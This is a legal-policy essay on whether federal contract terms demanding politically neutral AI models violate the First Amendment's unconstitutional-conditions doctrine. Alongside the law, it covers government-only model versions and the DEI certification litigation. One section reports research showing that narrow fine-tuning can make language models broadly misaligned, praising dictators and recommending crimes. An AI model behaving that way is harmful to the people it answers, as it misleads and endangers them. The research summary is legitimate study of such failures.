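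*Perry* doesn't require the government to pay for anyone's speech. Congress lets donors deduct gifts to charities only if the charities do no substantial lobbying. Taxation With Representation, a nonprofit group that campaigned on tax policy, argued that this limit was an unconstitutional condition, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983). Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a tax deduction works like a subsidy and that Congress had merely declined to subsidise lobbying. The group could use deductible gifts for its other work and lobby through a sister organisation funded by non-deductible donations. The tax authorities apparently required only separate incorporation and adequate records, which Rehnquist didn't consider "unduly burdensome".

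Federal law once barred public radio and television stations from broadcasting editorials that gave their management's opinions if they took grants from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to noncommercial stations. The government defended the ban partly as a refusal to subsidise editorials. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban, noting that a station with only 1% of its income from these grants couldn't editorialise even with the other 99%. The Court added that the ban would have been valid if stations could have set up affiliates to broadcast editorials with nonfederal money.

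The broadcasting case has the most in common with a neutrality condition. Congress had banned editorials regardless of their political views, and the government argued that the ban kept stations from becoming outlets for partisan views. The Court struck down the ban, so a condition can be unconstitutional even if it treats all opinions alike.

### *AOSI* and the pledge against prostitution

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), or *AOSI*. In 2003 Congress authorised billions of dollars for private organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. It barred the use of this money to promote prostitution or sex trafficking. It also required recipients, with a few exceptions such as the World Health Organization, to have a policy "explicitly opposing" both practices. Agencies made recipients state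 their opposition in the award document.

The American organisations that sued wanted to take no position on prostitution, because condemning it publicly might offend some host governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes, one of the groups they were trying to protect from HIV. They also feared having to censor what they said at conferences and in publications paid for with private money. They accepted the spending ban and challenged only the pledge.

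They won six to two, with Justice Elena Kagan taking no part. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an organisation that dislikes a funding condition can normally be expected to decline the money, even if the condition affects its speech. But he distinguished conditions that specify which activities Congress wants to pay for from those that use the money to regulate speech "outside the contours of the program itself".

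Roberts put the pledge in the second category because it dictated what the organisation itself believed, and an organisation can't profess one belief while spending federal money and then deny it "on its own time and dime". The pledge had to be doing more than restricting the use of federal money, since the spending ban already ensured that none of it would promote prostitution. Scalia, dissenting, described the pledge as a way of choosing suitable partners. Roberts replied that agencies could also end a grant later if the recipient broke the pledge, and that the government had admitted it wanted recipients to adopt its stance.

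During the lawsuit the government tried to fix the problem by issuing guidelines that let a recipient work with an affiliate that hadn't made the pledge. The two had to be sufficiently separate, based on factors such as their legal status, staff, accounts, premises and signs. This resembles the arrangement that satisfied the Court in *Regan*, but Roberts held that it couldn't work here. If the affiliate was truly distinct, its speech wasn't the recipient's. If people identified the two with each other, the recipient could express its real view only "at the price of evident hypocrisy". An affiliate can make up for a ban on speaking by speaking in the recipient's place, but it can't withdraw a statement of belief that the recipient has made in its own name.

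The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013), published two weeks after the ruling, advised Congress that the government has wide latitude over the message it funds within a programme but may not control recipients' speech outside it.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the pledge was common sense. He wrote that a programme to encourage healthy eating needn't hire an "American Gourmet Society" that has nothing against healthy food but doesn't insist on it. In his view, the government takes sides whenever it campaigns against smoking, and it may choose helpers who share its aims. Scalia saw no coercion, because the organisations were as free to stay neutral as they had been before the money existed. He also saw no connection between the boundary of a programme and the First Amendment. Because money is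 fungible, he argued, an organisation that does its AIDS work with federal funds has more of its own to spend on undermining federal policy. Roberts answered that the government had offered no evidence that its grants simply replaced private money.

Scalia's argument about coercion is hard to reconcile with *Perry*, since Sindermann was also free to keep talking and look for another job. Scalia's complaint about the boundary is stronger, since Roberts conceded that the line is "hardly clear". That lack of clarity causes most of the difficulty in applying *AOSI* to AI contracts.

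### Foreign affiliates

The 2013 ruling freed American organisations from the pledge but left it in force for foreign ones, including the plaintiffs' overseas affiliates, many of which shared their names and logos. The plaintiffs sued again and lost 5–3 at the US Supreme Court in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020). Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned mainly that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights and that the law treats separately incorporated organisations as separate even when they work together. If people attributed an affiliate's pledge to the American group, he wrote, that resulted from the group's choice to affiliate, not from government compulsion.

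Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that people attribute speech based on who seems to be speaking, "not on corporate paperwork they will never see". If a court ordered the organisers of the Boston parade in *Hurley* to display a banner they rejected, he reasoned, it would distort their message even if the banner hung on R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot, which has no rights of its own. Kavanaugh's opinion doesn't contradict that example, since he agreed that the government may not always force one speaker to carry another's message. The example helps AI developers because it means that a model's lack of rights doesn't settle whether an order about the model's output violates the developer's rights.

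The 2020 decision otherwise helps the government. A developer that operates wholly abroad can't use the doctrine, though an American subsidiary could. If a developer complains that a federal term affected its other products, the government can also use Kavanaugh's reasoning about voluntary choices to respond that the developer may have chosen to sell everyone the same model.

### Four levels at which a condition can operate

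Suppose a housing department is buying a model whose developer has deliberately trained it to treat discrimination as the main reason fewer black families own their homes. The department wants the model to set out several explanations without choosing between them. It could make that demand at four levels, from the instructions for a single chatbot to the developer's company-wide policies.

The narrowest demand, for a system prompt that applies only to the department's own deployment, is almost certainly constitutional, because the prompt changes only the answers the department pays for. A developer that objected would be asking the government to pay for speech the government doesn't want, as Taxation With Representation did.

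The best argument against the prompt comes from *Velazquez*, a case about lawyers for poor people, in which a restriction was unconstitutional even though it applied only within the funded programme. But *Velazquez* has little bearing on a chatbot that explains the department's own services and doesn't argue anyone's case against the department.

If a prompt isn't enough, the department might require **a separate government version** with different weights, while letting the developer keep selling the original. That is probably constitutional too, because it resembles the two organisations in *Regan* and the separate clinics in *Rust*. The objection that two models with the same brand name would contradict each other, which is the hypocrisy that troubled Roberts, seems weak. A printer doesn't profess the beliefs in a customer's pamphlet, and the developer can announce that the government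 version follows the government's instructions.

A better objection is that a second model may cost far more to train, test and maintain than the second incorporation and bookkeeping required in *Regan*. Rehnquist noted there that he had found no rule that would make a lobbying affiliate impossible in practice. If no developer could afford a second model, developers would not in practice be free to keep the original. The government could answer with Scalia's view that the lobbying affiliate was never essential to the result in *Regan*, but Roberts and five other justices rejected that reading in *AOSI*. A court would therefore need evidence about whether a developer can change a model for the government alone, and how much that would cost.

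By contrast, a term that expressly required the developer to change its **base model**, the trained model underlying everything it sells, would probably be unconstitutional, provided the court accepts that the developer's training choices are expressive. A bank's analyst and a student writing an essay would then also get the answer that the department prefers. *League of Women Voters* is the closest precedent. A developer with 1% of its revenue from federal contracts would have to remove an opinion from the product that brings in the other 99%, just as the stations had to give up editorials they could have funded with their own money.

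The Court called its holding in that case narrow. At the time, the fairness doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial issues in a balanced way. The Court considered this much less intrusive than the ban on editorials because it called for more speech rather than less. The department could similarly argue that it only wants the missing explanations added. But the Court had allowed closer regulation of broadcasters because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, and no such scarcity prevents a company from offering another model.

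The government's strongest reply is that nobody made the developer sell one model to everyone. Federal purchasing standards often change commercial products without violating anyone's rights. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, gives the example of section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep separate federal and commercial lines. The example isn't conclusive, because accessibility isn't an opinion, but Kavanaugh's reasoning in 2020 also supports the government. If the contract accepts a separate version and the developer retrains its base model to save money, a court will probably treat the effect on its other products as the result of a business decision.

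This reply fails if the contract sets standards for the commercial model, or if a separate version isn't feasible. So the same retraining could result from an unconstitutional condition under one clause and from the developer's own choice under another.

The department could go further and make demands about **the company's policies or public statements**, such as requiring the developer to adopt a policy against "woke AI", withdraw its published reasons for the original training or stop criticising the executive order. These demands are very close to the pledge in *AOSI*, and a court would almost certainly strike them down. A court would probably also strike down a term that made the developer delete part of its published usage policy for every customer. An any-lawful-use term is different, because it sets the usage policy aside only for the government. It may have other problems, but the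 developer can still keep the policy elsewhere and defend it in public.

In *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, Simona Grossi (2026) argues that a developer's publicly stated safety principles are its own speech. In her view, the government may disagree with a company, reject its terms and buy from someone else, but it may not use its administrative powers to destroy the company's business over its opinions. Grossi, a law professor, is not a neutral observer, as she filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department.

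Scalia made the opposing argument, and Roberts left some room for it by writing that *AOSI* wasn't about the government's ability to enlist people who already agree with it. A military buyer could say that it needs a supplier it can trust, and that a company which publicly condemns a programme might support the software half-heartedly or withdraw it during an operation. That worry is reasonable, but the contract can address it directly by requiring reliable service and penalising interruptions. A pledge of loyalty would then be unnecessary, as the pledge against prostitution was once Congress had banned spending on it.

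The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) comes near this level. As Tillipman describes it, the memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies, including firms that work only as subcontractors. An agency could fairly end a contract because a firm repeatedly failed to deliver what its federal contracts promised. Ending one because the firm refused to do similar work for private customers, or publicly opposed that work, would raise the problem in *AOSI*.

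### Which level the executive order reaches

As worded, the order seems to apply to the model itself, including its training, but not to the company's beliefs. The White House defined an LLM as a model "trained on vast, diverse datasets", which describes the trained model rather than a chatbot with a particular prompt. Agencies may buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the two principles, and the sentence beginning "Developers shall not" concerns what developers encode into a model. From this wording alone, an agency couldn't be sure that a neutral system prompt would make a slanted model acceptable.

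Other parts of the order are narrower. The contract terms must require that "the procured LLM" comply, and a developer could satisfy them with a separate government version. The order does not require a developer to give private customers the same version, change its policies for them, or state a belief, and the preamble expresses reluctance to regulate the private market. The order also lets developers meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, which would make little sense if only the base model mattered.

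Vought was similarly ambivalent in his memo. He applied the requirements to any LLM an agency buys, regardless of how the agency plans to use or adapt it, so an agency that plans to add its own neutral instructions must still inquire into the model. But he told agencies to look for enough evidence of compliance at the level of the model, the system or the application, "as appropriate", and he counted customisable instructions and filters among the relevant controls. He excluded rules about AI use outside government, as well as AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration.

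A court could reasonably read all this as a standard for the product the government receives, and courts usually prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional conflict. A facial challenge based on unconstitutional conditions would therefore probably fail. A developer would have a much better case if it offered a compliant government version and an agency rejected it because the commercial version still had the original default. Each clause's wording would also matter. The Department of Energy's phrase "model or configuration adjustments" leaves room for a fix limited to the government's version, while GSA's June draft, which referred to the selection of training data, left much less.

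### Defining the programme to include everything

The line in *AOSI* depends on what counts as the programme, and the government writes the description. It could describe buying software for a housing department as part of building a national supply of trustworthy AI. Changing the base model would then fall inside the programme, and so might a company-wide policy. Rhodes (2013) warned soon after the decision that officials could manipulate a programme's scope as a pretext for regulating what citizens believe and say.

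Roberts quoted the Court's warning in *Velazquez* that Congress can't always recast a condition as a definition of its programme, because the First Amendment would then become "a simple semantic exercise". The warning provides no test, but his reasoning in the case is more useful. The government had described the eradication of prostitution as one of its purposes, but Roberts didn't treat that as decisive. He looked at whether another term already controlled the use of the money, and whether the recipient could still express its own view elsewhere. A court can ask the same questions about an AI contract. If the department's chatbot already gives balanced answers, a further demand about the commercial model does nothing for the department's users.

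Government lawyers would undermine their main defence, that the executive order regulates only what the government buys, if they relied on the order's preamble to show that the programme includes the commercial market. The preamble could support that broad definition because it begins with the role of AI in how "Americans of all ages" learn and get information, which concerns the public rather than federal employees.

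A contract also gives a judge firmer evidence of its limits than a large grant programme does, because it identifies a product, a period and a group of users. Those details won't settle every case, especially when one set of weights serves many customers, but officials would find it hard to argue that a contract for 5,000 federal users covers the model's answers to everyone else.

### Buying software and giving grants

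*Regan*, *League of Women Voters* and *AOSI* all concerned subsidies. A grant usually supports work the recipient already wants to do, whereas a purchase gets the government something for its own use. The government can therefore argue that it needs more freedom as a buyer. Nobody thinks an agency must buy an encyclopedia it considers biased, and the agency shouldn't have to prove in court that its reasons for preferring another were narrowly tailored.

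That argument is persuasive for the product itself, including the system prompt and the separate government version, and it makes restrictions on both easier to defend than a similar restriction on an artist's grant. It is much less persuasive for a developer's other products and its public statements, because the department doesn't receive those. Sindermann's case also involved a purchase, in a sense, because the college was buying a teacher's labour a year at a time. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended protection against retaliation to independent contractors, in a case brought by a man who hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and criticised its officials.

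The comparison with an ordinary customer also leaves out the government's other powers. Tillipman points out that the government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business, and that no private customer has all three roles. A developer that turns down a bank's terms loses only that customer, but turning down a term in every federal contract means losing all the agencies, and perhaps also the contractors that need a compliant model for their own federal work.

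Scalia defended the pledge in *AOSI* because prostitution was relevant to preventing HIV, but even he wrote that his principle wouldn't let the government bar companies from bidding on defence contracts for refusing to condemn prostitution. On that reasoning, the Army could insist that logistics software calculate fuel loads correctly, but it would struggle to justify making the supplier's consumer chatbot stop treating systemic racism as real.

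## Whether a model can be changed for the government alone

Developers can change a model's behaviour for one customer without changing it for others. Anthropic has done this for US defence and intelligence agencies. A court applying *AOSI* would need to know how well the change works and how much it costs, and both depend on the method.

### Prompts, filters, copies and base models

The cheapest way to change a model for the government alone is to write a new system prompt. The weights stay the same, so one set of servers can run the model for a housing official under one prompt and for a student under another. The only recurring cost is the computing needed to process the extra lines.

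Prompts work fairly well on the subjects they cover. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, compared prompting with training on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With five politically slanted economics answers in the system prompt, the model's other economics answers moved most of the way towards those of a copy trained on the full set. On unrelated subjects, the prompt usually had much less effect than the training. Prompting therefore suits an agency that wants balance on a few known topics. It is weaker against refusals. Training on insecure code had made the model behave badly, but putting examples of such code in the prompt did not, and the researchers took this as a sign that prompts can't override safety training. A developer facing a no-refusal condition might therefore have to retrain the model.

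A developer can also switch filters on or off for each customer. A filter can block an answer but can't make one more balanced, and it can be crude. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) gives the example of Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor whose name OpenAI had filtered. ChatGPT wouldn't answer questions about him unless the user added his middle initial. Removing a filter takes little work, but it ends a refusal only if the filter caused it.

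If the behaviour comes from the weights, the developer can copy them, fine-tune the copy and give the result only to the government, leaving the original unchanged. The training can be cheap. Graham and his co-authors used between 50 and 200 examples per copy. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifting the political stance of four models with a single graphics processor, though these must have been much smaller than the models agencies buy. The larger costs come afterwards, because the developer has to test the whole copy again, run it separately and repeat the work whenever it releases a better model.

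Retraining the base model changes it most deeply. A developer can remove sources from the data, give its human raters new instructions or rewrite the values it trains for, and everything it later builds on that model inherits the changes. No developer would pay for that just to win one ordinary contract, but developers train new models regularly, and adding a neutrality rule to a scheduled training run costs comparatively little. This is the main reason to expect that a government term could end up in the models everyone uses.

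Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so a vendor can make a version for the government without the developer's help. GSA's June draft made this difficult. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors had to ensure that a model was "developed and monitored" under the unbiased AI principles. A vendor can't change how another company developed a model. The draft also passed duties down to the model's publisher. According to Will, Nvidia objected that this would exclude publishers of open models from government work because they couldn't fulfil those duties.

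### Claude Gov and the other government versions

The best-documented government version of a model is Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it in her ruling of 27 August 2026 in Anthropic's suit against the Defense Department (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*).

The department has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Lin called it a set of "dedicated models for national security users". The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt but can't affect what the model does, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

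The usage policy also differs. By January 2026 the version for the department's partner platforms had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits the parties disagreed over. Anthropic can't enforce those limits by technical means, because it can't view the department's prompts or alter a model after delivering it. To change a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department test before approving.

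So a leading developer can maintain separate models, safeguards and policies for a large government customer. Claude Gov is weaker evidence that a developer can do this for political neutrality, since the differences Lin described concern security work. Not every agency uses Claude Gov. The Centers for Disease Control had requests refused in 2025 because it was using the commercial model.

A government label on a product doesn't always mean different weights. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) describes Gemini for Government as including Gemini, Google's AI platform and tools, and cloud products with a high-level federal security authorisation. That description covers packaging and security rather than changes to the model. *openai government ai infrastructure explained* (ragtech, 2026) lists OpenAI for Government as a similar package and raises the question of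 whether changes made for the executive order stay inside government systems. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI, whose package is called Grok for Government, announced that they would also offer custom models to some national security customers. An ordinary civilian agency, though, may well get the same model as everyone else, on more secure servers and with its own prompt.

### Side effects of narrow training

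A separate copy protects other customers from the government's changes, but those changes may affect more than the subject the government had in mind, because training a model on a narrow task can alter its behaviour on other tasks.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises their result. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't have caused it. Other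 data can have a similar effect, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports. After training on risky financial data, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B went from no misaligned answers to 40.7%.

Graham and his co-authors looked for a political version of this effect, using training data that would pass moderation. They prepared three sets of answers to 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, one leaning right, one leaning left and one balanced, and trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each. Another model rated the copies' answers for political lean on ten dimensions outside the training data. On average, the right-leaning copy moved 0.19 to the right on the rating scale, and the left-leaning copy moved 0.17 to the left. The balanced copy also moved to the right of the original. Since models typically start left of centre, some of that shift may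 have been towards the middle.

Another of their datasets, closer to what a neutrality condition covers, contained 50 workplace questions answered in the style of a human-resources consultant who explains individual problems in structural terms. Training on it moved the model 0.15 to the left across other subjects, almost as far as the openly left-leaning economics answers had. Training a model to avoid such explanations might also shift its answers on other subjects, though the researchers didn't test this.

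Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data helped only partly. The left-leaning economics copy kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original on all ten dimensions, while the right-leaning copy differed significantly on only two.

Other measurements suggest smaller or less predictable effects. When Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen2.5-32B to favour sports teams from either the American South or the coasts, using just under 100 examples for each. He expected the first copy to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both changed their answers to nine political questions, but in similar ways and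 with no consistent lean. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 on a scale from 0 to 9, while the original model almost always gave 9. Some of the copies' explanations were gibberish.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a standard political test, but that the political content of the training data made no distinct difference. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data.

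Developers may learn to prevent such side effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that suppressing one component of a model's internal activity during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. That experiment concerned misalignment, not politics. A developer would also still have to test widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open-weight models across thirteen training datasets, reports that two models with the same overall score can misbehave in entirely different ways.

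The political experiments used small datasets and did not reproduce any developer's full training process, so their numbers won't carry over to a commercial release. But given their results, a developer would find it hard to promise that changing a model's answers about race and sex won't affect its other answers. The government bears that risk if it has a separate copy, but private customers bear it if they share a common model with the government. A contract term about diversity could then alter the answers a bank's staff get about taxes or the environment.

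### What federal business is worth to a developer

The government's direct purchases are small compared with what the largest developers earn. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same maximum. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). At that rate, the two-year maximum is little more than one day of the company's revenue, though it was a larger share in 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller.

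The first civilian deals brought the companies almost no money. *A Dollar a Year* (Token Runner, 2026) gives the August 2025 prices as $1 per agency for OpenAI, $1 for Anthropic and 47 cents per agency for Google. OpenAI has since moved to charging by use, in an agreement that lasts through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic did the same in October, with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its 47-cent offer to the end of February 2027.

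GSA estimates that its AI deals have saved $1.4 billion against list prices for about 3.5 million federal employees, which is roughly what the same access would cost without the discounts. Even if agencies had paid that whole sum to Anthropic in a single year, it would have been less than 2% of the company's annualized October revenue, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts at about $81 billion.

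These sums understate the government's influence, because private companies also react to what it does. Anthropic told Lin's court that exclusion from all federal and defence-contractor business would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about associating with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation. The customers were reacting to a blacklisting, which is much harsher than losing a bid under a neutrality condition. Still, a developer could reasonably fear the government's hostility more than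 the loss of government contracts.

### One model for everyone

Critics of the executive order predicted that it would also affect the public. The Brennan Center argued that a student researching climate change with ChatGPT would probably get answers similar to an Environmental Protection Agency employee's. An Associated Press story quoted a prediction of "massive influence in the industry". But a former federal AI official told Route Fifty that the order could lead to "different classes of models", one for agencies and one for everyone else.

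There is no public evidence that any developer has changed its public model because of the order. Some may have, since outsiders can't see why a company chose its training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, but a company that sells to voters of both parties has its own reasons to want a model that both trust. GPT-5, which OpenAI reported as less biased than its predecessors, came out two weeks after Trump signed the order, almost certainly too soon to be a response to it.

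Given the revenue figures, developers also have little reason to spoil a successful commercial product for a federal contract. But for the same reason, a developer may not maintain a separate model for a civilian agency that pays very little. It will probably offer a system prompt first. It is more likely to train a single model for everyone if agencies reject system prompts, or if they apply a test like the Department of Energy's every year and the developer finds it simplest to train its next release to pass.

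### When the effect on other customers is the government's doing

*AOSI* sets no minimum amount of outside speech that a condition must affect, since the pledge was a single statement of policy. A contract that required a developer to change its public model's answers on even one subject would therefore be open to the same objection. But if a developer trains its common model to be neutral about diversity programmes and the model's answers about taxes accidentally drift to the right, the government didn't ask for that drift, so a court would probably treat it as evidence of how heavy the burden is, not as a separate violation.

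Justice Kavanaugh's reasoning about affiliates suggests that a developer would struggle to blame the government if it changed everybody's model only to save money. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would make it even harder for users to sue on the ground that the executive order had made their chatbot blander. In that case, the Supreme Court held that social media users had no standing to sue federal officials over platforms' decisions to remove posts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing them.

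Whether a developer can afford a separate version depends on how much it sells to the government. Suppose testing and running one costs $5 million a year. A developer with $100 million in annual federal sales can pay that, but one with a single $1 million contract can't. If the agency also refuses to accept a system prompt as a way to comply, the smaller developer can comply only by changing its public model, so in practice the condition also restricts what it says to private customers. The government could reply that one neutral version can serve every agency, so a court should compare the cost with all the federal business open to the developer. That reply works well against Google but poorly against a start-up with only one realistic federal customer.

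What officials say outside the contract could also make the government responsible for changes to a developer's public model. The Brennan Center raises the possibility that a chatbot's answer goes viral, offends the administration and leads to threats against the developer's federal contracts. If the answer came from the public version, the administration would be objecting to something it hadn't bought. A developer that changed its public model in response would have good grounds to blame the government, even if keeping a single model for all customers also saved it money.

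## Lawsuits over diversity terms in federal contracts, and what they show about an AI challenge

No court has yet decided whether a neutrality condition interferes too much with a developer's other business. Judges have ruled on a similar question about another federal term, which requires contractors and grant recipients to promise that they run no unlawful diversity programmes. The comparison is close because Trump used executive orders to make agencies include both terms in their agreements.

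### Two versions of the promise

The diversity terms first appeared in Executive Order 14173, which President Trump signed on 21 January 2025. It required agencies to put two terms into every contract and grant. Recipients must certify that they don't operate "any programs promoting DEI" that violate federal anti-discrimination law, and must agree that obeying those laws is material to payment. That wording brings in the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly make false statements to get federal money, so a wrong certification could lead to a fraud case as well as a lost contract. An order signed a day earlier directed agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts.

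Trump didn't define DEI in the certification order. The words "any programs" extend the certification to work that no federal money supports, while the words about violating the law narrow it. The judges disagreed mostly because they weighed these phrases differently.

The second version is Executive Order 14398 of 26 March 2026, "Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors" (Cooley, *Executive Order Targets Federal Contractors Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities*, 2026). It applies to contractors but not to grant recipients, according to a guide by LDF (2026), a civil rights law group. Agencies had until 25 April to add a clause in which contractors certify that they don't engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities" in connection with performing the contract. The order defines these activities as "disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity" in areas such as recruitment,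 contracting and access to programmes (Arnold & Porter, *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities*, 2026).

Law and the Workplace's *New EO Targets Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities by Federal Contractors and Subcontractors* (2026) describes the new order as narrower than the old one because it covers only race and ethnicity, and clearer because it includes a definition, but broader in the kinds of activity it covers. Contractors must hand over records on request and report their subcontractors' violations. Foley & Lardner's *Federal Contractors Face New DEI Compliance Obligations Under Recent Executive Order* (2026) lists cancellation, debarment (a ban on federal contracts) and False Claims Act liability among the consequences of a breach.

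### The trial courts disagree about the 2025 certification

Judge Adam Abelson of the federal court in Maryland ruled first, in February 2025, in a case brought by the city of Baltimore, the American Association of University Professors and an association of university diversity officers. He stressed the certification's breadth, finding that contractors had to certify there was no DEI "in any aspect of their functioning", including work outside the federal funding (quoted in Best Lawyers). He also expected organisations to drop lawful programmes because they couldn't tell which ones the government considered illegal, and he called this exactly what *AOSI* prohibits (reproduced in National Law Review). He blocked the certification nationwide, but the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, suspended his order three weeks later.

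Judge Matthew Kennelly in Chicago agreed with Abelson about the certification. On 27 March 2025 he granted a temporary order to Chicago Women in Trades, a nonprofit that promotes gender equality in the skilled trades. Fortune's *Federal judge halts parts of Trump's anti-DEI executive orders* (2025) described the order as limited in scope. On 14 April he issued a preliminary injunction that protected every contractor and grantee of the Labor Department. According to JD Supra's *Illinois Federal Court Upholds Nationwide Injunction*, he kept it in place even after the Supreme Court cast doubt on injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit. Kennelly also relied on *AOSI*, because the certification covered programmes that no federal grant paid for, and the government wouldn't explain what made a DEI programme illegal. But he changed his mind about the order to end equity-related grants,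 and held in April that it probably didn't violate the First Amendment.

Two other trial judges read the certification narrowly. On 2 May 2025 Judge Timothy Kelly in Washington, D.C., denied relief to the National Urban League, a civil rights group, and two other nonprofits. He reasoned that the government needn't subsidise the exercise of a right, and that nobody has a right to violate anti-discrimination law. Three days later, government lawyers sent his opinion to a California court to support their case there, with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025).

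In the California case, *San Francisco AIDS Foundation v. Trump*, Judge Jon Tigar agreed with Kelly about the certification in June 2025. He wrote that the First Amendment may protect people who advocate breaking the law but doesn't protect "activities that directly violate antidiscrimination law". On that reasoning *AOSI* doesn't help the challengers, because illegal conduct is unprotected whether or not federal money pays for it. But Tigar blocked the order to end equity-related grants. The government appealed, and in February 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) informed the Ninth Circuit of a new Fourth Circuit decision.

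### The Fourth Circuit's decision

That decision, of 6 February 2026, carries more weight than the trial rulings because it comes from an appeals court. Chief Judge Diaz (2026) wrote for the three-judge panel that threw out Abelson's injunction in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*. The plaintiffs suspected that officials regarded all DEI as illegal. "Perhaps, but the Certification Provision doesn't say that," Diaz replied. The phrase "any programs" gave him "some pause, but not enough". If an agency misread the law, a contractor could dispute the reading when the agency tried to enforce it.

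Diaz cited *AOSI* only in a footnote about equity-related grants. The government's lawyer had confirmed at the hearing that agencies would end a grant because of the work it funded, not for unrelated reasons, such as an employee putting pronouns in an email signature. Diaz wrote that ending a grant for unrelated reasons "would implicate the First Amendment". He didn't apply *AOSI* to the certification, the only term that covered unfunded programmes, presumably because he thought it required only compliance with the law.

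Diaz did not answer the best part of Abelson's reasoning, which is that a promise to obey an unclear law can make a cautious organisation abandon lawful speech. When he decided that the plaintiffs could sue, he agreed that a person of ordinary firmness would avoid anything "arguably promoting" DEI. But he gave this effect no weight when he considered whether the certification was constitutional. He seemed uneasy with the result. In a separate concurrence he wrote that the evidence suggested officials had ended important programmes "by keyword", and that he was leaving other questions for later "reluctantly".

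### The 2026 order in court

The challenge to the 2026 order then went to Abelson. Groups representing university faculty and minority business owners had filed it in April, arguing that Trump had treated all DEI as illegal discrimination and that his order covered protected speech. On 14 October 2026 Abelson refused to block the order while the case continues. He concluded that it covers only intentional racial or ethnic discrimination, "conduct that is already prohibited by federal law" (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that the challengers hadn't shown that the order was likely to violate free speech.

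Democracy Forward, the legal group representing the plaintiffs, said after the defeat that Abelson had confirmed that the order covers only what a contractor does on the specific contract containing the clause. That reading fits the clause's wording about performance of the contract, though the losing side has an interest in describing the ruling this way. If that reading is correct, the main objection under *AOSI* no longer applies, because the term doesn't extend outside the contract. It would also explain how the judge who struck down the 2025 certification could let its successor stand.

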